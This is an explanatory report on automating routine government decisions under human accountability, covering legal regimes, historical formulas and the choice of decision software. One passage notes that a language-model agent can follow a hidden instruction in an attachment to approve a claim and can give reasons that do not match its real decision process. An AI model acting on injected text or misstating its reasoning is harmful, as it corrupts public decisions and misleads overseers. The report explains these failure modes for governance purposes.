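# Automating routine collective decisions while humans remain accountable

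## What it means to automate a collective decision and stay accountable for it

A collective decision is a decision that somebody makes in the name of a group and that binds all its members, including those who disagreed or took no part. A national budget and a housing cooperative's vote to replace the roof are both collective decisions. A clerk's refusal of a building permit is a less obvious example. The clerk has no personal power to stop anyone from building and acts only on authority that comes from voters and their representatives. Elections, referendums and members' votes still settle the large questions, but most collective decisions are small ones like the clerk's, and governments have begun to hand these to software. The United Arab Emirates has a national programme for doing so, and in 2025 Albania gave a software system called Diella the title of minister.

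In a hypothetical city with 150,000 voters, software decides 50,000 cases a year on permits, benefits and small grants, while the voters themselves decide a few matters, such as the budget and the land-use plan. The software handles about 200 cases every working day. At twenty minutes each, they would occupy about ten full-time officials, and there are too many to put to a vote. If the software gets one case in a hundred wrong, the city makes 500 mistakes a year.

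### Setting, applying and adjusting a rule

Suppose a city council sets a rule that a café may put tables on the pavement for 200 euros a year if at least 1.5 metres stay clear for pedestrians. An official applies the rule by measuring the pavement outside one café and granting or refusing the permit. If the council also provided that the fee rises each January with consumer prices, by at most 4 percent, whoever works out the new fee adjusts the rule within limits. Economists call this adjustment indexing when it is based on a statistic. *The More It Changes, the More It Stays the Same?*, a chapter on tax and pension policy, defines indexing as the use of a statistical measure to determine changes in legal rules "that then take effect automatically".

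A routine decision is made often and either applies a settled policy to a case or adjusts a detail within limits already set. A major question is about setting or changing policy, rights or large commitments, and should be decided by voters or their representatives. The line between the two depends on how the council words its rules. If it had written that officials may refuse tables that would crowd the pavement, it would have given them discretion, which is the freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes. After a few hundred refusals, the city would have a policy on crowding that no one had voted for, and the same would be true if software made those decisions.

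To set rules as well as apply them, software would have to work out what citizens want. Programs can already collect thousands of opinions and condense them into a statement of the group's view. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) recommends using these tools to help a group understand itself, and warns against using them to make binding decisions. It argues that a group has no will that exists apart from some procedure for finding it out. An opinion poll assumes that a random sample is a small copy of the population, while Pol.is, a platform where participants write statements and rate one another's, picks out statements that otherwise dissimilar people endorse. Each method gives a reasonable picture, but the pictures may differ, and no independent fact settles which is right. This warning applies far more to major questions than to the café, because the council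 has already voted for the 1.5-metre rule and nobody needs to guess at the collective will to apply it.

### Advising, deciding by default, deciding alone

The same software can have different powers over the café's application. If it only advises, it reports that the tables would leave 1.4 metres and recommends refusal, and an official looks at the file and decides. If its recommendation is the default, the refusal takes effect after, say, ten days unless an official stops it. If the process is fully automatic, the software sends the refusal at once, and an official sees it only if the café owner complains.

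From here on, an automated decision means one that takes effect without a person having judged the individual case. This includes fully automatic refusals and default refusals that nobody reviewed. It also includes many decisions where the software nominally only advises, such as when an official signs 200 recommendations a day without reading them. An automated mediator is software of this kind that stands between the members of a group and their collective decisions, settling routine matters and often preparing the votes on major ones.

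### What accountability requires

Politicians use "accountability" for almost anything good in government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later survey of the field, keeps essentially the same steps.

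Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even if none is imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without being able to punish anyone, and because a forum may also praise. Consequences can include a fine, a minister's resignation or the ordeal of explaining oneself on television.

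This definition excludes several things that people commonly offer in place of accountability. A city that publishes its source code is transparent, but publication alone doesn't mean that a particular body has examined the code and demanded answers. Consulting residents before the launch is participation, whereas accountability concerns conduct after the fact. An off switch gives the city control, a broader concept that includes giving orders or cutting a budget, which direct conduct without requiring anyone to justify it.

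Now suppose the software refuses the café. It sends the owner a clear letter: the pavement is 3.2 metres wide and the tables need 1.8, which leaves 1.4 instead of the required 1.5. The owner measures the pavement and finds that it is 3.6 metres wide. The city had widened it two years earlier, and the software used an old map.

The letter explained the refusal well enough for the owner to find the error. A system built on a language model could also answer her follow-up questions fluently, but her next questions are about the city's conduct. She would want to know who decided to rely on that map, whether anyone checked it against the road works, and how many other cafés got the same letter. The software might retrieve relevant records, but it did not choose the map and cannot justify the choice. A court or a council committee can judge the refusal wrong and reverse it. But the software has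 no job to lose, no money to compensate the owner for a lost summer, and no reputation that publicity could damage. Engineers can and should correct or retire it, but that is control rather than a consequence for the software. Any meaningful consequences fall on the city, its officials or its supplier.

Bovens also observes that accountability has much of its effect in advance, because people who expect hard questions change what they do. A head of permits who expects to appear before the council has a reason to check the map before launch, but the software runs such a check only if somebody builds it in.

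Finding the right person is harder. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. So many people handle a policy that an organisation's conduct comes to rest on "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The refusal involves the council that chose 1.5 metres, the surveyors who kept the map, the company that wrote the program and the manager who approved its use. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to proceed. It can hold the organisation answerable as a whole, so the café owner doesn't have to find out who did what. It can start with the person at the top, who may then question subordinates. It can hold any member answerable for everything, which Bovens thinks suits only small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is the fairest method but needs the most evidence. The first is the most useful for the café owner, although it may not give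 anyone inside the city a reason to be more careful next time.

### Two formulas that governments let run

Legislatures handed decisions to formulas long before computers could process applications. Until 1972, American public pensions followed a table in the statute and rose only when Congress voted to raise them. As inflation climbed to about 5 percent in the late 1960s, some critics complained that these rises outran prices, and others that pensioners lost money while they waited. According to a history published by the Social Security Administration, which pays the pensions, both groups came to support automatic rises tied to the consumer price index. The agency's *1972 COLA Amendments* records that Congress adopted them, along with an immediate 20 percent increase, as a rider to a bill on the federal debt limit.

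When politicians index pensions, they give up the chance to vote for increases in an election year. Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, examined indexing in six areas of federal policy, at a time when programmes with such provisions made up more than a third of the federal budget. He concluded that politicians often cared more about avoiding blame for unpopular outcomes than about claiming credit for popular ones. They probably also wanted to save money: the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Faces Dilemma on Retiree Cost-of-Living Hike* (1985) recalled that both parties hoped to remove the temptation to vote for large election-year increases. Wilbur Mills, who had chaired the House committee responsible for taxes, remembered telling colleagues that Congress was giving up "a good political plum", but he got only 36 votes.

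The formula mistakenly counted inflation twice. A new pensioner's benefit depended on past wages, which tend to rise with inflation, and on the table, which the law now also raised with inflation. In a simplified case where wages and prices both rise by 5 percent, the starting pension rises by 10.25 percent (1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025). Without a change, the starting pension of an average earner retiring at 65 was projected to rise from 42 percent of previous earnings in 1974 to 67 percent by 2050, and many low earners would have received more in retirement than they had earned at work. The fund's trustees reported a serious long-range deficit by early 1974, and Congress replaced the method in December 1977. After the change, people born between 1917 and 1921 generally received less than slightly older people with similar careers, and some were still petitioning Congress in the 1990s.

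Elected members could always change the formula and had to defend the change in public, so accountability survived, though it worked slowly. But in 1985, when Congress considered skipping one annual rise to save $6.8 billion, a member of the House tax committee told the Los Angeles Times that a freeze looked "very unlikely". CBS News' *Social Security sets its 2027 COLA increase at 3.6%* (2026) reports that the next rise will reach more than 75 million people, and that pensioners' groups want to replace the current price index with one that follows the spending of older people, who pay more for healthcare. Choosing between the two indices is a policy decision, although the annual calculation looks like clerical work.

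The distribution of seats in the US House of Representatives became automatic after a deadlock. The Constitution requires seats to be divided among the states by population, and Congress had usually enlarged the House after the census every ten years so that no state lost a seat. Doing so after the 1920 census would have added 60 members to a crowded chamber, and that census was the first to count more urban than rural Americans. Congress argued for most of the decade without redistributing the seats. In 1929 it fixed the House at 435 members and left the calculation of each state's seats to the executive branch.

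Napolio and Jenkins (2022), in *Conflict over Congressional Reapportionment*, analysed eight votes from the period and found that self-interest mattered most. Republicans from states due to lose seats were about 41 percentage points less likely to support reapportionment than Republicans from states due to gain them. The bill passed after its sponsor removed the requirement that states draw compact districts of roughly equal population, so the struggle moved from Congress to the state legislatures. This is good evidence of deadlock and bargaining, but weaker evidence that members wanted to escape blame. Still, a vote that took a seat from a member's own state was plainly awkward to explain at home.

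The calculation itself is short. The Congressional Research Service's *Apportionment and Redistricting Process for the U.S. House of Representatives* (2026) describes the current method, which dates from 1941. Every state receives one seat. For each further seat, the state's population *P* gives a priority value:

*P* / √(*n*(*n* − 1)), where *n* is the number of seats the state would then have.

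The remaining seats go to the 385 highest values. A state of 4 million people has a value of about 2.83 million for its second seat and 1.63 million for its third, while a state of 2 million has 1.41 million for its second. The larger state therefore gets its third seat before the smaller one gets its second.

According to the Census Bureau's summary of the legislation, one act made the apportionment of House seats automatic "unless Congress intervenes", which is a default in the sense used above. *Reapportionment, Nonapportionment* (2018) calls it a "machine that would go of itself". In *House Arrest*, Bouk (2021) objects to this automation. He treats the 1929 formula as an algorithm that has constrained Congress for a century, and argues that such choices "lock in the logics of the present". The House still has 435 seats, and after the 2020 census the average district held 761,169 people.

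Anyone with the census figures can check the seat formula by hand. Permit decisions are harder to automate because the software must establish facts about a particular café. If it learned its criteria from past cases, there may also be no short formula to check.

### How far to automate

Advocates of wide automation point out that officials get tired, differ from one another on identical files and sometimes favour their friends. A program can apply one standard to all 50,000 cases, and writing it forces a council to state precisely what it wants. Advocates also argue that not every official needs to understand the software, just as a food inspector can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works, provided somebody has shown it to be accurate. A city can measure whether a given system makes fewer errors than the people it replaces. But the comparison with a thermometer is somewhat too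 favourable to the software, since a thermometer does one simple thing and permit software also embodies someone's reading of the rules. Software can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, as the pension formula was.

A more cautious approach would be to automate only decisions where the rule leaves nothing to judgment once the facts are known. This is appealing because the council has already made, in public, every choice that needs defending. But the café case seemed to meet this condition, and someone still had to judge whether the map was reliable. A council keen to automate may also replace flexible rules with rigid ones, so that a café in a dead-end alley with no pedestrians loses its tables because it is ten centimetres short of the required space.

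Others hold that people should keep a right to a human decision, at least where the stakes are high. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency cut off certain welfare benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court decided what procedure was due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government. Accurate, cheap software could do well on that test even if no one listened to the claimant. Defenders of the right reply that a hearing has value beyond accuracy, because a person in trouble deserves the attention of someone who can understand it. Critics answer that human decisions reintroduce human prejudice, and would rather automate the decision and guarantee a conversation with an official alongside it.

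Bovens's definition narrows this dispute without settling it. It requires a person or body that must explain the refusal and may face consequences for it, but that person need not have decided the case. The city could automate the café permits and make its head of permits answerable for thousands of decisions she had never read, provided that she could inspect the system, stop it and have it changed.

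## Sorting routine decisions from major ones

A city that delegates some of its decisions has to separate major questions from routine ones, and decide which routine decisions software may make alone and which an official should still judge. It needs both distinctions because applying a settled rule to a single household can still seriously harm that household.

### Six tests and three decisions

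Officials can sort most decisions by asking how much a mistake would hurt the person affected, whether the city could undo it, whether the rule leaves room for discretion, whether the city has reliable data on the relevant facts, how much residents dispute the underlying policy, and how many people a single fault would affect. The table applies these questions to three decisions in the hypothetical city: renewing a resident's parking permit, ending a family's housing benefit because its income appears to have risen, and closing a branch library.

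| Test | Parking-permit renewal | Ending a housing benefit | Closing a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | A parking fine, or a few days of parking elsewhere | Unpaid rent, possibly eviction | A neighbourhood loses a service |
| Reversibility | Complete, within days | The city can repay arrears but cannot return a lost home | Low once the city has sold the building |
| Discretion | None | Little in the calculation, more in cases of hardship | Almost complete |
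| Data | Good: registers of addresses and vehicles | Uneven: income records lag behind events | Good on visits, poor on what the branch is worth to its users |
| Dispute over the policy | Low | Moderate | High |
| Reach of one fault | Thousands of drivers | Hundreds of families | Everyone who uses the branch |

Software can renew the permit, and the council or the voters should decide about the library. The housing benefit is harder to classify. Ending one family's benefit is a routine decision that only applies an existing income limit and doesn't call for a vote. Suppose, though, that the city renews 10,000 permits and reviews 2,000 housing benefits a year, and the software gets 1 percent of each wrong. The permit mistakes would inconvenience 100 drivers, whom the city could refund. The benefit mistakes could leave 20 families unable to pay their rent. An official who spent twenty minutes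 on each benefit review would need about 670 hours a year, or two-fifths of her working time, and less if she read only the files where the software proposed to stop payment.

Whether a decision can be reversed depends on how soon it is corrected as well as on the type of decision. If the city restores a family's benefit within a week, the hardship is brief, but if it takes three months, the family may have moved out of their home before the city pays the arrears.

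The city also has to combine the six answers. If it averaged them, a clear rule and an uncontroversial policy could offset the risk of eviction. It would be safer to apply each test separately. Serious harm, poor data or an outcome that is hard to undo would each be enough to send the case to an official. Wide discretion or a live dispute would send the underlying question to the council, because an official reviewing individual cases can't settle a policy dispute. The number of people a fault would affect mainly determines how thoroughly the city should test the software before using it. With separate tests, however, an overly cautious city could find one objection to almost anything and automate nothing.

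The discretion test is also easy to get around. A council could resolve to close any branch that averages fewer than 100 visitors a day for a year. Software could apply this rule, because it leaves no discretion and a door counter provides good data. But the council would have made the major decision when it chose the number 100, perhaps without naming a branch or facing the people who use it.

### Where four countries put the line

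EU data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, explains that this right does not apply where EU or national law authorises such decisions and provides suitable safeguards. Member states differ in which automated decisions they allow.

Germany's general rule is section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, which the legal scholars Ludwigs and Velling date to 1 January 2017. As reproduced in lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, it lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and there is neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is discretion over the outcome, such as whether to refuse café tables that the rules would permit. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is latitude in judging whether a vague condition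 is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* contains a typical permission, which lets regional public broadcasters automate their notices about the broadcasting fee, with the same two exclusions.

Because of the first condition, a German authority cannot automate a new field simply by buying software. But section 35a doesn't take into account how much harm a mistake would do, and it isn't the only German rule on automation. In *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, a lecture on algorithmic administration, Guckelberger (2024) points out that tax and social law permit full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. In those fields, the administration itself chooses whether to automate. A housing benefit would normally come under social law, so a decision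 that could lead to a family losing its home is subject to the weaker restriction.

Most German states have adopted section 35a for their own authorities. In one of them, Baden-Württemberg, an amending text from the state parliament (Landtag) adds a useful duty. An authority that uses automatic equipment must consider relevant facts the applicant reports that the automatic procedure would miss. To comply, the authority needs some way to take a case out of the automatic process, so that a person reads, for example, a tenant's explanation that her income rose only because her employer paid three months' overdue wages at once.

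Finnish authorities can automate decisions under a general law, without a separate provision for each field, according to slides from Hankeikkuna (2023), the Finnish government's project register. Finlex's *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023), which amended the Administrative Procedure Act, sets the conditions, in force since 1 May 2023. Software may decide a case if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For example, an official could judge whether a resident's disability justifies a reserved parking space, and software could then calculate the fee and issue the permit. The person affected must be able to request a free review, unless the decision grants the whole claim and concerns nobody else. Under the general law, software cannot decide that review.

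A companion act, Finlex's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), requires a natural person to write the processing rules in advance. This appears to leave little room for software that derives its own criteria from past cases, and Traficom says it does not use learning AI for automated decisions. Before launch, the authority must issue a deployment decision that gives its legal reasons and identifies who made it, and must publish the decision on its website. It must also name someone responsible for quality before launch and someone responsible for monitoring and errors afterwards. For at least five years, it must be able to show which rules it applied in any case. The owner of the refused café could have used such a deployment decision to find out who approved the process that relied on the old map.

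Austria has recently chosen a more permissive approach. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that the National Council, the lower house, passed a law on fully automated decisions in September 2026. Heute's *KI statt Beamte*, citing heise.de, says that the law covers cases involving discretion. The government is to list suitable subjects by regulation. According to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), the responsible state secretary told the committee that only mass decisions, such as those on uniform grant applications, would qualify and individual building permits would not. Authorities must test the system, monitor it and be able to intervene at any time. An objection within two weeks, with or without reasons, cancels the decision, and the authority must decide again. Austria thus relies partly on the recipient to sort the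 cases. That may work for a business with an accountant, but a tenant who is afraid to open official letters could easily miss the deadline.

Canada grades whole systems by their expected impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most federal departments, sets four levels, ranging from small, brief and reversible effects at Level I to very large and irreversible ones at Level IV. Under the directive's 2023 text, software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The system also needs approval from the department's most senior official at Level III and from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, at Level IV. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments in June 2025 strengthened transparency, testing and senior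 officials' accountability. Under guidance dated May 2026, the extent of human involvement still depends on the level.

That guidance, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, explains how a department finds the level. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If it earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, it may deduct 15 percent from its risk score. A final score of up to 25 percent of the maximum means Level I, up to 50 percent Level II, up to 75 percent Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

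A benefits system with 95 risk points, or 56 percent of 169, belongs in Level III, so a person must make the final decision. If the department has consulted widely and documented its safeguards, it may deduct 15 percent, which leaves about 81 points, or 48 percent. The system then drops to Level II and can decide alone. Safeguards should count for something, but here the deduction removes the requirement for a human decision-maker, who might have noticed if the safeguards failed.

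Because the points are added up, low scores in other areas can offset a severe impact. The 20 questions about impact, which cover rights, health, income and reversibility, are worth at most 52 points, and a system that scored all 52 would still need about 35 more from other areas to reach Level III. Under the guidance, departments should choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On risk questions, this treats unknown risks as low, whereas a cautious assessor would assume they were high. Still, the questionnaire covers harm and data quality, which section 35a does not, and departments must publish the results.

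Canada's rules on automated decisions also cover systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. But the rules apply only to decisions about clients, meaning the people and businesses a department serves. Software that ranked libraries for closure would seem to fall outside them, even though its ranking could in practice determine which libraries close.

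### The programme in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates started with a target of moving half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is software, usually built on a language model, that plans steps and carries them out through other software. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced the target in April 2026. Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* quoted him as saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time".

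The minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, later described how the government had arrived at one half. Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored* reports him saying that officials mapped all government services and found that about 70 percent could tolerate some AI, while in the other 30 percent the risk of a mistake was too high. He mentioned some document renewals as low-risk work and called any effect on a person's livelihood "a red line". If the target is counted in services, the government has to convert about five in every seven of those it thinks can tolerate AI, which leaves little room to exclude services that officials later find they misjudged.

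The first agents were more modest than the announcement. The National described four, launched in May 2026. One supports procurement teams, one helps verify and review data for tax audits, one finds information for staff who answer the public, and one manages IT services and assists technicians. The staff-information agent clearly assists people who remain in charge, and the procurement agent appears to do so too. The National did not describe any of the four as granting or refusing anything to a citizen. A month earlier, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company, told Computer Weekly that the country could reach 50 percent if AI-assisted services counted, but that complex autonomous decisions were still constrained.

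The government has also built what Al Olama called a control tower. Every federal AI agent must connect to it, and it logs each agent's actions and reasoning so that people and other AI systems can continuously audit them. If an agent harms a citizen, he said, the institution that deployed it is responsible. Auditors could use the log to establish afterwards that an agent had exceeded its authority, but not whether the government was right to give it that authority.

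In November 2026 the UAE cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and the launch of FedAI, a shared platform for government bodies. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the aims, which include training 80,000 employees, cutting the time government operations take by at least half and improving the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 percent. The last aim needs a definition, because an office that already decides 95 percent of cases correctly cannot become 90 percent more accurate, though it could cut its errors by 90 percent. The main target has also become less clear. In May, *Al Gergawi* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, described a transition "to Agentic AI models". In November, WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) referred instead to "models supported by Agentic AI", a description that might also fit a clerk using a good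 search assistant.

The government does not appear to have published the map of services, the criteria that produced the 70 and 30 percent, or a rule for what counts towards the half. Without these, residents cannot tell which side of the minister's red line a particular benefit falls on.

### Letting software grant and people refuse

A city can also divide decisions by their outcome. In one-sided automation, software may approve an application but only a person may refuse one, so any application the software cannot approve goes to a person. This suits applications where a wrongful refusal hurts someone and a wrongful approval does the city little harm.

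Finnish Customs works this way on a large scale. In 2022, software made about 3.6 million of its roughly 3.76 million decisions, or 96 percent. That left about 160,000 for people, a large but feasible workload. The software accepts a declaration if written rules allow it. If Customs is not going to accept the declaration, an official hears the customer and issues the decision. To check quality, officials also take over some cases the software could decide, chosen at random or by risk criteria. Customs doesn't use automated decisions for sanctions.

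Customs lists exceptions that let software reject some requests to cancel an import declaration and close a case when the customer lets a deadline pass without acting. The second exception is easy to overlook, but a lapsed application can leave a person in the same position as a refused one. Finnish law does not generally require the one-sided design either. *Automated decision-making*, from the Legal Register Centre, another Finnish authority, refers to automated negative decisions and explains that the person concerned can apply for a review. But an authority that automates only full approvals affecting nobody else doesn't have to offer that review, which gives it a reason to choose the one-sided design.

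Some governments go further and grant benefits or permits without deciding on an application. Austria already pays family allowance and assesses some employees' tax without anyone having to apply. According to an explanatory text from its parliament (Parlament Österreich), such "no-stop" procedures should make public benefits easier to obtain. Under deemed approval, which needs no software, a permit counts as granted if the authority fails to answer in time. Germany's federal government reported in June that its interior ministry had drafted wording on deemed approval for a bill planned for the end of the year (Bundesregierung, 2026).

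In the hypothetical city, one-sided automation could save most of the labour. If software approved 45,000 of the 50,000 cases, the remaining 5,000 would take one official about a year at twenty minutes each. But approvals can also do harm. A permit for late-night music benefits the bar at the expense of the family upstairs, which is why the Finnish exemption from review excludes approvals that concern another party. If the city has 100,000 euros for small grants, each approval leaves less for later applicants, so software that pays the first eligible ones effectively refuses the rest. A family that is overpaid a benefit may have to repay the excess after spending it.

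Mistaken approvals are also harder to find, since people rarely appeal against getting what they asked for. The random checks at Customs are therefore essential to the design. Applicants whose cases go to an official may also have to wait. If the software quickly approves people with simple, well-documented lives, migrants, the self-employed and families who have just moved will make up much of the queue. Even if they all get their permits eventually, a café that has to wait until September misses its summer trade. An official who sees only the files that the software declined to approve may also start to read each one as a recommended refusal.

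For a housing benefit, the city has to decide what counts as an approval. A payment that continues but drops from 400 euros a month to 300 has been partly granted and a quarter of it refused. The safest definition is the one used by Customs' corrections unit, which sends a case to software only when the applicant's claim is granted in full.

### Forty small changes

All these methods judge one decision or system at a time, but small decisions can add up to a large one. Suppose a bus line has 60 departures a day, and the council lets software cut them by up to 3 percent whenever passenger numbers fall below a set level. Each cut easily passes the six tests. Some passengers wait a few minutes longer, the city could restore the service the next week, the rule is precise, the passenger counts are accurate, and almost nobody objects to matching buses to demand.

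After forty such cuts, the line has 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30 percent, of its original service, roughly 18 buses a day. Each cut also made the line less convenient, so some passengers bought cars, ridership fell again and the software made another cut. The operator can now truthfully report that hardly anyone uses the line. If the council then votes to close it, it will be confirming an outcome that the software mostly caused. The café fee from the previous section could also change a lot through small steps. At the maximum rise of 4 percent a year, 200 euros becomes 296 after ten years, although the council at least approved that annual limit in a public vote.

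Under the existing rules, the combined effect of forty cuts to the bus line would probably go unnoticed. A Finnish authority must make a new deployment decision when a change requires it to reassess the conditions for automation. A Canadian department must update its assessment on a schedule and when a system's functions or scope change. But the cuts would not change the bus software, and a scheduled review might reveal the trend only if the reviewers compared timetables across several years.

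The simplest remedy is to measure every change from a fixed baseline. The council could allow the software to cut service by at most 10 percent from the last timetable members approved. Three cuts of 3 percent would leave 91.3 percent of the service and a fourth would leave 88.5 percent, so the fourth would go to the council. Only the council could set a new baseline.

The city still has to choose which cuts to add up. If it has ten bus lines of equal size, a 10 percent limit on cuts to total service would let the software eliminate one line. A separate limit for each line would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop a neighbourhood from losing a tenth of its buses, a tenth of its library hours and its only post office, each through a different department. Limits by neighbourhood would catch more of these combined losses but require more paperwork and more votes. A sensible city would probably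 set limits for the services that residents can't easily replace and accept some gradual change elsewhere.

### Who draws the line

Deciding which kinds of cases are suitable for software is a greater power than deciding any one of those cases. Someone who classifies parking permits as suitable affects 10,000 drivers a year, compared with one driver for a single permit decision, and may later add housing benefits to the same category.

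In Germany, section 35a gives much of the power to sort decisions to whoever makes the legal provision, while tax and social authorities keep it themselves. Austria's government is to exercise it by regulation. A Finnish authority classifies its own cases within the general law, and a Canadian department answers the questionnaire about its own system. The government of the Emirates sorted its services but seems not to have published the result. Self-classification has a practical advantage, because the people who run a benefit know where its records are unreliable, but their budget also improves if they classify the system as low risk.

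The people who sort decisions may be biased against automation as well as towards it. Officials who fear for their jobs may describe simple work as delicate, and politicians may call an unpopular choice technical. Weaver found that politicians often cared more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, which suggests that they are strongly tempted to do this. If a council can say that a library closed because it fell below a visitor threshold, its members may never have to defend the closure in person.

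Classifying decisions as routine or major sets policy for thousands of later cases, so it meets this report's definition of a major question. The council should vote on the list of automated decisions and the limits attached to each, and any department that wants to add an item should have to ask in public. The council should also vote when a software update lets the software end a benefit it could previously only continue, though it needn't vote on every update. An auditor outside the department could also draw, say, 200 routine decisions a year at random and sort them again without seeing the department's classification. If the auditor classified many of them differently, the council would have good reason to reopen the list.

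The council still has a conflict of interest because it writes the list and may want to keep certain subjects off its own agenda. The main argument for letting citizens reclassify a decision themselves is that an outside auditor can expose this practice but cannot force a vote.

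## How the software decides, and how one fault reaches every case

Once a council has listed a decision for automation, someone has to choose the software. Public bodies use coded rules, statistical risk scores and, more recently, language-model agents. These can produce different results for the same claim, and each leaves a different record for a council or court to examine.

### One claim in three systems

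In the hypothetical city, tenants with a monthly income of up to 2,000 euros receive 400 euros a month towards their rent. The council's rule counts wages in the month the tenant earned them. One tenant earns 1,500 euros a month, but her employer ran short of money, paid her nothing in March or April and transferred three months' wages in May, so the national wage register shows 4,500 euros for May. She has written to the city to explain, and under the rule she keeps her benefit.

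With coded rules, a programmer translates the law into fixed instructions. The software fetches the tenant's address, household and wages, compares 4,500 with 2,000 and stops the benefit. Her letter has no effect because the program has no field for it. The city can explain the decision exactly, since an engineer can run the same instructions on the same data and find the line that stopped the benefit. The fault is in that line, where the programmer used the date wages were paid because the register lists no other date. Every tenant whose wages are paid late will lose the benefit for the same reason.

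Such explanations get harder as a system ages. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) examined how Dutch agencies use coded rules to pay child benefit and assess income tax. After years of additions, the rules had become virtually untraceable, and even IT experts could not separate them from the rest of the administrative process.

A statistical risk score comes from past cases. An analyst gives a program thousands of old files, some of which contained an overpayment, and the program calculates how much weight each feature of a file should have. A very simple score might be:

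*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = −3 + 2.2*a* + 0.8*b*

Here *a* is 1 if the tenant's recorded income has jumped, *b* is 1 if she has moved in the past year, and *p* is the estimated probability that the city is paying her too much. A tenant with neither feature scores about 5 percent. The tenant with the late wages also moved last winter, so her *z* is 0 and she scores 50 percent.

The city can use the scores to choose which files an official should check. Suppose 100 of its 2,000 housing benefits are too high, and officials who check the 200 highest scores find 60 of them, compared with about 10 if they checked 200 files at random. The other 140 tenants on the list, or 70 percent, receive the right amount and would wrongly lose their payments if the city acted on the score alone. The city could tell the tenant that a jump in income and a recent move raised her score, but neither is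 a legal ground for ending a benefit. If the score used hundreds of features, the city might be able to give only an approximate explanation.

The typical fault of a risk score comes from the old files. If officials used to check migrants more often than other tenants, they found more of the overpayments among migrants, and the program will count migration as a sign of risk. Officials then check migrants even more often, and the new files appear to confirm the score.

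A language-model agent receives a goal in ordinary words, such as "review this tenant's entitlement", and has access to the file and other software. It might query the wage register, open the tenant's letter, request her payslips and conclude that the 4,500 euros covers three months. It then drafts a decision to continue the benefit or, if the city allows it, carries the decision out. The agent does better than the coded rules here because it can use a letter that no programmer anticipated.

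The agent's errors are also hard to anticipate. It may misread a payslip, invent a missing figure or accept a forged letter as proof. Because a language model takes in documents and instructions as the same kind of text, a hidden line in an attachment can act as a command to approve the claim. Afterwards, the city can check which documents the agent opened and what it did. It can also ask the agent for reasons, but the model generates these like any other text, and they may not match what produced the decision. Running the agent again on the same file may produce a different decision.

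Agencies often combine these methods. The Dutch tax authority received about 11 million returns a year when Zouridis and colleagues studied it. Coded rules settled about 90 percent of them, and fraud-risk rules picked out the rest for officials.

### Discretion moves to the designers

The programmer who chose the date of payment decided the case of every tenant with late wages without opening a file. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this kind of power passed from caseworkers to designers in two areas of Dutch government.

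Officials who awarded student grants once knew many of the applicants and had great freedom to decide whom to help. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. In the mid-1960s the department began to use computers, at first to store data and print decisions. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals, and after a new law in 1986 the computer decided alone. A person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

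Speeding fines changed more abruptly. A police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. In 1990 the government moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law. Cameras and a central collection agency took over most of the work, and the fine became fixed regardless of the circumstances, even if a sign was missing.

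Students and drivers benefited from automation in some ways. Software does not judge applicants by what a caseworker might happen to notice, such as who came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. But designers still had to define vague terms and decide which databases to connect. The designers of the student-grant software, for example, translated the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm that an administrative court later rejected. Their mistake affected every student whose case the algorithm handled, while a caseworker's would have affected only her own applicants.

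Bovens and Zouridis see this mainly as a problem of political control. Hierarchies, objection procedures and courts had gradually restrained the officials who decided individual cases. But the software's designers were in effect writing general rules, and it was unclear who they answered to.

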